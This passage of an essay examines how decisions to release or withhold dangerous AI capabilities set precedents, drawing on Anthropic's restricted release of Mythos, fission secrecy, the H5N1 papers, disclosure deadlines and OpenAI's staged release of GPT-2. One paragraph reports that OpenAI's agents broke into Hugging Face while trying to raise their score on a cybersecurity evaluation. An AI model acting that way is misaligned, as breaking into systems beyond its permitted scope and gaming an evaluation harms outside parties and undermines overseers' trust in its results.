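# How releasing dangerous AI capabilities sets precedents for developers and governments

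## The direct harm of a release and the precedent it sets

When a company finds that its newly trained AI model can discover flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them, it can publish the model, give it only to selected users, or keep it in house and say nothing. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had faced a similar but less serious choice in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, and at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse.

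The *direct risk* of a release is the expected harm people will do with the capability beyond what they could already do without the release. Whatever the company decides, other developers and governments also learn what a company in this position does, whether anyone objects, and how much money it gives up. The *precedent effect* is the resulting change in their own later choices. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) argued that the care developers take with weaker systems sets a precedent for stronger ones. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* made the same claim about the handling of Mythos, but neither estimates the size of the effect.

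### What a developer can do with the model

Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ordered the release options by how much of a system outsiders can reach. At the closed end, only the developer's staff use the model, and the public may not know it exists. Under *hosted access*, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can log what people ask, refuse some requests, limit how many they send, and cut off users who abuse the model. With *open weights*, the developer posts the model's learned parameters for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the file once others have copied it, and whoever runs it can more easily disable its *safeguards*, which are the refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring that limit harmful use. A fully open release adds the training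 data and the code.

Developers also decide who gets access and when. In a *restricted release*, they admit only chosen or verified users. This works best with hosted access, since a restricted download depends on every recipient keeping the file private. In a *staged release*, they publish weaker versions first and watch for misuse before releasing stronger ones. Leaks can disrupt a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

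The harm from a release is harder to judge for cyber capabilities because attackers and defenders both use them to find flaws. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser can help a thief break in or help the browser's maker fix it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats advanced AI as largely neutral between attack and defence in this sense, but argues that attackers often have the easier job, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system. Just Security notes that organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install a patch after its release, and that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws. A model that can write an exploit within minutes or hours of finding a flaw makes that delay far more dangerous.

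This is the appeal of a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have the capability before the public does. The window helps those defenders, but schools, hospitals and small utilities outside it must wait for the resulting patches to reach them, and many run old systems that have no patches.

### Direct risk is a comparison

A new model's direct risk comes from the attacks it adds beyond those the same people would have carried out with a *substitute*, meaning another model or method that gives them much the same capability. Counting every attack carried out with the new model therefore overstates its direct risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals would break into 100 companies in a year using the new model, and 90 using the best tool already available. The release would add ten break-ins. If there were no substitute, it would add all 100, minus any the criminals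 could have carried out through their own skill.

Opponents of withholding a technology argue that if enough people want it, some other group will build and release it anyway. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports this view and responds that a delay can still matter if defenders use the time, as computer security researchers do when they tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Even a capability that seems alarming may be unlikely to be used. The paper lists factors that decide whether anyone uses a dangerous capability: whether malicious actors have noticed it, what skills and resources it takes, and whether the return is good enough for them to keep going.

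Whittlestone and Ovadya separate beliefs about present risk from beliefs about future need, and the precedent a release sets matters because of future need. Two people who agree about a model's direct risk can therefore disagree about its release. If both think the model nearly harmless, one may still want its developer to practise caution because much more dangerous models will arrive soon and good habits take time to form, while the other expects no such models for decades and sees little reason for it.

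### When a precedent becomes a norm

A single decision sets an example, which becomes a norm if developers come to expect the same conduct of one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow it. The normative expectation is that enough others think people ought to follow it, and some people must also expect that those others may punish a breach.

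Bicchieri counts a common behaviour as a norm only if people's preference for it depends on what others do. Tooth-brushing is not a norm in this sense, because people brush their teeth whether or not their neighbours do. Similarly, a developer that would hold back a dangerous model whatever its rivals did is not following a norm when it holds one back. Observers cannot tell from a developer's behaviour alone whether it is following a norm.

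Her treatment of the prisoner's dilemma shows why expectations matter so much. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A narrowly selfish player defects whatever the other does. If cooperating means restricting a dangerous model and defecting means releasing it, the game resembles the position that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) ascribed to the leading developers. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third, and cooperating alone last. Two such players each do best by matching what they expect the other to do, so either mutual restriction or mutual release sustains itself, and one conspicuous decision can shift what everyone expects.

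*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms spread among states in three stages. During *emergence*, committed advocates persuade a few actors to adopt a new standard. If the norm reaches a tipping point, which many never do, a *cascade* follows, in which others adopt it through imitation and peer pressure because they want legitimacy or the good opinion of their equals. In the last stage, *internalisation*, people stop debating the standard. For example, it took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote, but about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted the norm. Some states also matter more than others. A country that neither made nor used land mines, for example, could do little to advance the ban on them.

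The model fits AI developers only loosely. There are only a handful of leading companies, so a third of them is one or two, which is hardly enough for others to follow as a crowd. The point about critical members applies better. If one developer able to build a dangerous cyber model posts the weights, restraint by all the others loses much of its purpose. Whittlestone and Ovadya also observe that AI researchers have long expected one another to share their work, and restriction has to compete with that older norm.

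### Five ways one decision reaches the next

Others may copy an *example*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has built a strategy on this, which he calls the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. He also told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that rivals had followed Anthropic's policy on responsible scaling within a few months. Amodei has an interest in both claims being believed. Examples of release can spread in the same way, once a developer has published something dangerous and suffered no consequences. Cautious examples can also fail to spread. Critics called OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages futile or a publicity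 stunt, and The Decoder judges that staged release did not catch on.

*Competitive pressure* usually favours release. A developer that publishes a strong model takes customers its rivals will want to win back, while withholding a model leaves customers for others to take. Amodei concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that recruits, customers and the press can reward caution strongly enough to counter it. He also admits that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that its lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees about how this influence works but disagrees about its net effect. He argues that Anthropic's conduct induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks the safety on offer is far too weak to justify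 this.

A release can also shift the baseline of available risk, even if no other developer imitates it. Once a capable model is public, the next comparable one adds less direct risk because a substitute already exists. Each later developer can truthfully call the extra harm from its own model small, even as the total grows. A *marginal-risk clause* in a company's safety policy formalizes this reasoning by letting the company relax its safeguards because rivals have already released something comparable. If the first developer restricts its model instead, the next developer's release carries its full direct risk for as long as no one else publishes a comparable model. The baseline can also improve if defenders repair old flaws in the meantime, leaving fewer to exploit with a later model.

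A developer can provide *proof of feasibility* without releasing anything. Once it announces a capability, every competitor knows that the capability is achievable and that money spent pursuing it will probably not be wasted. Just Security expected the limited release of Mythos to raise the stakes for Chinese companies trying to keep pace with American ones, though this is an argument about incentives rather than a record of what those companies did. Software makers also learn from an announcement that they need to patch faster, so a developer that stays silent to avoid alerting its rivals also leaves defenders without a warning.

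Finally, *governments react* and may impose testing or licensing requirements, which bind even developers that would not follow another developer's example. Just Security wrote that after the Mythos announcement, the White House was reportedly considering a procedure for vetting new models before release, and in June 2026 Amodei saw many policymakers growing more willing to act. But a government can also conclude that it needs the capability for itself. European allies with little access to Mythos had reason to consider building their own frontier models, which would increase the number of developers deciding what to release.

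A release that goes badly can reverse several of these pressures at once, because the example becomes a warning and officials lose patience. The evidence from 2026 is only indirect, because that year's most prominent failures happened in testing, not after a public launch. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* links wider support for caution to a run of such incidents at four companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that by 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also delayed early training of its next model by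 six weeks, a step Amodei called proactive and not a response to a specific danger. Visible failures can evidently make developers more careful, but it is unclear how long that care lasts.

### An illustration with numbers

A small formula puts the two effects on one scale. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented values:

total effect = D + N × Δp × H

Let D be the direct harm of the release, N the number of later similar decisions, Δp the change in the probability that each one leads to an unrestricted release, and H the added harm if it does. Suppose D = 1, N = 10 and H = 20, so that later models are much more dangerous than the present one.

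| Δp | Precedent term (N × Δp × H) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| −0.05 (backlash) | −10 | −9 |

If the release makes each later developer five percentage points more likely to publish without restriction, the precedent does ten times as much harm as the release itself. At a tenth of a percentage point, the precedent adds little to the direct harm. The two harms are equal when Δp = D / (N × H), which is half a percentage point here. The last row shows that a precedent can also reduce later harm, but it is not a recommendation to cause accidents.

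The formula leaves out a lot. It treats D and H as net of any defensive benefit, and it holds Δp constant, although in a cascade each decision would alter later ones. The baseline channel makes the terms even harder to separate, because an earlier release can make later ones more likely while reducing the harm that each adds. The result also depends on H. If later models are no more dangerous than this one (H = 1), a five-point shift yields a precedent term of only 0.5. Trends in model capabilities provide some basis for estimating H, but estimating Δp requires knowing what other developers would have done had this one chosen differently, which nobody observes.

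Counting later decisions will not establish how much a precedent raises the probability of an unrestricted release (Δp). Suppose each of ten later releases had a 50% chance of being unrestricted without the precedent. A Δp of 0.05 would raise the expected number of unrestricted releases from 5 to 5.5, but chance alone routinely moves the number by one or two. To detect a Δp of 0.05 by ordinary statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 1,500 decisions made under the precedent and as many made without it.

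The remaining evidence, timing and motive, is hard to interpret. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted users a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that guarded releases might become normal. The timing suggests that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic was not alone in considering such a strategy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, also questions whether the leading companies needed an example. If the post is right, Δp was close to zero for those companies. The post expresses more concern about developers of open models, who seem to take safety less seriously and might or might not change their behavior when they reach the same capability.

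When someone breaks a norm and tries to justify it, the justification is also indirect evidence that the norm is forming. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still used land mines in Korea, which it would not have needed to do if no norm against them had been forming. Similarly, a developer that takes pains to justify publishing a dangerous model gives indirect evidence of a norm against such releases, even while breaking it.

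## Before 2019: disclosure of dangerous knowledge in physics, biology and computer security

Physicists, virologists and computer security researchers argued over whether to withhold dangerous findings long before AI developers did. Whittlestone and Ovadya drew on practice in biology and computer security when they discussed publication norms for AI in 2019. Historians of fission can also read the letters and cables in which physicists explained why they would or would not keep quiet. The AI cases mostly lack such direct evidence of motive.

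### Nuclear fission, 1939–1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, spent the mid-1930s looking for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He feared that it would make possible bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reports that Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They found secrecy alien to science, and they thought, correctly, that the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind could not produce a chain reaction.

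In January 1939 Szilard learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter said only that such a step might be needed and that a cable would follow if anyone agreed on one. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed with no cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

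Fermi and Szilard had also found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a reaction can sustain itself. He also thought that if the Americans withheld their results, Joliot would agree to do the same, because otherwise he would be sharing his results without seeing theirs.

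On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

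Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his group expected copies to reach Germany anyway. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringe of physics at Columbia. In Bicchieri's terms, they lacked the empirical expectation that others would comply. If they waited and others published, they could lose the credit and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report that the Washington group had already announced the same result made that loss seem more likely. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

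On 22 April Joliot's group in France published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia group released its papers too. The French estimate led George Thomson to warn the British government and led three German scientists to write to theirs. Official research programmes followed in both countries. The French paper had this effect because it showed that a chain reaction was feasible, not because anyone was imitating Joliot's decision to publish.

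Physicists stopped publishing on fission later, mostly because of the war. Those in Britain, France and Germany stopped after September 1939, while American journals carried on. The US government's uranium committee left censorship to the physicists. Szilard withheld one of his own papers and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back another, which predicted the element later called plutonium. Then, in June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making that element without seeing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he chaired, and within weeks it controlled what American scientists published on the subject. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit as France was falling that he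 would have opposed this six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Szilard's earlier example probably had little to do with that change of mind, although Breit had come to the problem through long conversations with him.

Withholding one result may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but agreed when Columbia's George Pegram asked too. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Weart claims only that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Keeping other results secret achieved less, because by February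 1940 groups in France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator.

Withholding research could also alert other countries to its importance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that these countries were building bombs and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin ordered uranium research to resume that September, but Flerov's letter may have had little to do with it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had been reporting on foreign bomb work since autumn 1941, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov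 Institute for science of the Great Victory*, although History Today's *Radioactive Leak* adds that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, at first suspected a trick. Flerov's inference was still sound, because physicists had published freely on fission until censorship began, and the sudden lack of papers suggested that they had found something worth hiding.

### H5N1 influenza, 2011–2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, separately submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Each had produced mutated viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60 percent of those with recorded infections had died. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts, and the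 board unanimously advised that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and said they had considered the harm such a precedent might do. The recommendation was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* both held off publishing the papers, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes. In January 2012 the papers' authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to the riskiest experiments, and US agencies that ran or funded such work agreed to observe it.

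On 30 March the board abandoned redaction, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the researchers had supplied new data and clarifications. The majority now believed that the mutations described did not make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that redaction might damage the international cooperation on which flu surveillance depends. To the six dissenters, Fouchier's data suggested that his viruses were as harmful as the natural strain. They also thought the surveillance systems of the time could make little use of the findings.

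So the reversal is poor evidence that scientists will not tolerate restriction, because the majority had also lowered its estimate of the direct risk. Redaction also had a practical problem, because without a secure way to share the full details with researchers who had a legitimate need, it would have kept flu surveillance teams as well as would-be attackers from seeing them. The government had promised such a system in December, but in March the board was still calling for one and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

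*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The researchers extended their 60-day pause to about a year. The lasting change was that officials began to look for danger earlier, when research was being funded and carried out. On 29 March, the day before the board's vote, the US government issued a policy requiring reviews of certain federally funded research on dangerous pathogens during the work. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added a special review before funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. From 2014 to 2017 the government suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. A funder can enforce such rules without every journal's agreement, but they apply only to laboratories that seek its funding.

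### Software flaws and the disclosure deadline

Computer security researchers face a smaller version of the same decision every day. In the 1990s many of them complained that software vendors ignored private reports of flaws, and some began to publish full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with working attack code. This embarrassed vendors into acting, but it also helped attackers exploit flaws before a patch existed. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passed reports to vendors, adopted a compromise: it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014 to find flaws, gave vendors 90 days. Both policies in effect gave defenders first access to the details of each flaw for a limited time.

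In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how long a vendor should have to patch a vulnerability before it is disclosed. In their model, the vendor decides when to release a patch, and a public body decides when to disclose the vulnerability. Left alone, the vendor patches too slowly, because its customers bear most of the damage from attacks. The public body can speed up the patch by shortening the period before disclosure, but disclosing before a patch exists exposes those customers to attack.

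A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that patching a flaw in *t* days costs the vendor 900/*t*, so faster patches cost more. Until the flaw is patched, customers lose 1 a day if it is secret, because some attackers find it themselves, and 25 a day if it is public. The vendor bears only 4 percent of these losses.

| Deadline for disclosure | Day of patch | Cost of patching | Customers' losses | Total |
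|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 30 | 30 | 750 | 780 |
| 10 days | 30 | 30 | 510 | 540 |
| 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 45 days | 45 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 90 days | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| None | 150 | 6 | 150 | 156 |

While the flaw is secret, another day's delay costs the vendor only 0.04, so it would take 150 days to release a patch. Once the flaw is public, another day's delay costs it 1, so it would release the patch by day 30. If the deadline falls between day 30 and day 150, the vendor releases the patch on the last day allowed. A deadline shorter than 30 days would not make the vendor any faster and would leave customers exposed until the patch arrived. In practice, the best deadline depends on costs that nobody knows precisely. The example also assumes that customers install patches at once. If they take weeks, disclosure does damage even when it comes on the same day as the patch.

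A disclosure deadline needs more than an announcement to become a norm. Eight years after CERT adopted its 45-day deadline, Arora and colleagues wrote that there was still no agreed policy. Project Zero's 90-day deadline had more influence, probably because the team applied it repeatedly and to powerful companies, including Google. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, over Microsoft's objections. Critics reasonably asked who had benefited from the two days. But other vendors learned that Project Zero would enforce its deadline, and each later case confirmed that expectation. Project Zero also soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for patches that were nearly ready.

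Many vendors may meet the deadline simply to avoid embarrassment, whether or not they approve of it. The word "norm" fits the researchers better, because they expect one another to give vendors a fair chance to fix a flaw, and they criticise both colleagues who publish too early and vendors who stall.

### Stuxnet and the claim of a licence

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, warned that other countries would conclude from the attack that such conduct was acceptable.

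Governments may have taken Stuxnet as permission to launch their own cyberattacks, but other explanations fit the later attacks equally well. In 2012 an attack that American officials attributed to Iran wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and in 2015 hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. Cyberattacks widely linked to Russia had already hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, and Iran had reason to retaliate whether or not it thought Stuxnet had made such attacks acceptable. Stuxnet also spread technical knowledge, since anyone with a copy could study how it worked.

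The claim that Stuxnet made other attacks acceptable may be true, but it rests on little more than the order of events. States that attack computers usually deny it, so they rarely offer the kind of justification that Finnemore and Sikkink used to detect a norm against land mines. Governments have even spoken against such attacks in public. In 2015, a few months before the Ukrainian blackout, a United Nations group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure.

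### When restraint spread

There were few important fission laboratories, so Szilard's friends could reach most of them by letter and cable within weeks. The small number also meant that a single refusal could defeat the plan to withhold results. Software disclosure works even though it involves thousands of researchers and vendors, because a researcher who finds a flaw can enforce a deadline without anyone's consent. Having few actors therefore matters most when one publication would make it pointless for everyone else to stay silent.

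People also have to see that others are complying. Joliot, in Paris, had only a cable to go on and could not see the papers that Columbia held back. Breit's committee solved this by working through the journal editors, who saw nearly every important American physics paper. It also promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates, so that physicists who kept quiet would not lose the credit. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications.

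A disclosure rule becomes more credible with repeated use. Project Zero could show vendors hundreds of earlier cases, while Joliot and the flu researchers each faced a request that nobody had made before. A vendor can also use its 90 days to write a patch, which makes the secret much less useful to an attacker. The 60-day pause in flu research was not going to produce a comparable remedy, and the fission censors had none either. Secrecy gained them time in the war, which was valuable only because Germany might otherwise have built a bomb.

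## 2019: OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco research company that had begun as a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue it one likely word at a time. OpenAI's showpiece was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. The model was less reliable than this example suggests. About half of its samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical subjects.

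OpenAI published a paper and a small version of GPT-2, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was unsure that it was right, but believed that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, as biologists and computer security researchers already had. It hoped that GPT-2 would give them a case to study. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later helped to found Anthropic.

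### Fear of misuse and the wish to set an example

For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane asked OpenAI's staff how they had decided to withhold GPT-2. Some had been seriously worried about misuse. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two later, at an airport, he generated fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus and alarmed his colleagues when he posted the samples for them.

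Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". He reasoned that progress was fast, and that if researchers did not start changing their habits while the change still looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. A second member of the policy team agreed that the decision was partly symbolic. The staff were also watching Google, whose researchers had suggested in January that a related model might generate realistic long articles. OpenAI expected Google to release its work as usual and wanted to shape the discussion first.

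OpenAI wrote about publication norms on the day of the announcement, so its staff did not invent the argument afterwards, though people who explain a decision a year or two later may make it sound more far-sighted than it was. Precedent probably mattered at least as much as the danger of GPT-2 itself. Even Cameron said he had been confused about that danger.

### Nine months of releases

In February, OpenAI had no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted the term "staged release".

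| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, a detector and a description of the model's biases |

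(The sizes are OpenAI's later counts. It had at first given the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May partly because many others could by then train an equally good model.

OpenAI gave four outside groups early access to the larger versions, under licences that barred them from passing the models on. Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text, the Middlebury Institute how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin how to detect its output.

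The Cornell researchers found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects a human working with the model. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had scored the credibility of three versions out of 10, giving 6.07 to the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 to the 774-million version and 6.91 to the full model. OpenAI cited the 0.19-point difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, which OpenAI had published in May, so a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can overlook a larger cumulative increase.

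Detection went less well. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 percent accurate, but in November its own caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. To see why 95 percent is too low, suppose a website receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It catches 950 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 4,950 human ones, so 84 percent of the flagged posts were written by humans. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 99 human posts, or 9 percent of the flagged posts.

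The Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. Yet OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. This suggests that the direct risk was low, but OpenAI could not monitor people who ran the released versions on their own computers, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

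### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in a blog post that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project during a university vacation. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was about 80 percent of what he needed. Google had given him computing time that he valued at $43,000.

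OpenAI meant its restriction to set an example of restraint, but it was part of what drew him to the project. He took it for corporate greed, and he thought the company had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it much cooler. He thought the restriction might put off established researchers but would make the model more enticing to a hacker.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the post, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team at the time. Clark described the potential misuses in more detail than the announcement had, referring to Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy thought the model was somewhat more harmful than he had believed, but he was still inclined to publish it.

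Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris granted that releasing this model, which generated babble, would probably do little harm. But he said the developers of far more powerful systems would need time to make them safe before letting anyone use them, and would be less likely to take that time if researchers expected everyone to publish at once. OpenAI's staged release was an early attempt to make caution normal, and Leahy's decision could help or damage that attempt.

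In terms of the first section's formula, Shlegeris put the direct harm (D) near zero and the harm of later releases (H) very high, so even a slight effect on later decisions (Δp) would outweigh everything else. Leahy reversed his position at once. He thought there was only a small chance that GPT-2 would become a case study in norms, but he did not want to be famous as the first person to break one. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". He decided that he had been part of the problem and did not release the model.

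Few cases offer such good evidence of motive. Leahy had announced that he would release his model, and he still planned to after hearing the argument about direct harm. He changed his mind after hearing the argument about precedent. But this is evidence from only one person, who admired Shlegeris's institute and had publicly invited people to persuade him. OpenAI's example alone had not been enough to stop him. Withholding the model also kept less from the public than he had supposed, because it turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

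### The replicators who published

On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a replica of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. In their tests, it was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the largest version OpenAI had then released. Their post, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, made roughly the opposite argument to Leahy's. They argued that because an attacker could build the model as they had, staged release would leave attackers with the full version while everyone else waited for it.

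How easily an attacker could have replicated GPT-2 is open to dispute. The students had used $500,000 worth of free computing. They said they had wasted most of it on ten versions, the first of which was the best, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. They had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice but got no reply, and they never spoke to the policy team. Nobody seems to have made Shlegeris's case to them before they published.

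In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. For example, a user could ask it to write in the style of an online forum for conspiracy theories. Salesforce's researchers argued that publication let other scientists check their results and gave defenders the tools they needed. They doubted that scientists could control misuse by policing themselves. They consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, but did not consult OpenAI.

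Google's cloud computing service had supplied the machines for all these projects, often for free. Training code for a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, so a popular model built on Google's chips would bring later users to Google. According to Gokaslan, the team that supplied the computing asked the students to publish quietly, to avoid a story about Google handing out dangerous computing power. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 had made such a release embarrassing for Google, but Google still supported the projects as marketing.

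Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, it said it was completing the staged release as a test case for developers of more powerful models. Cameron admitted that the number of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

### The arguments over withholding

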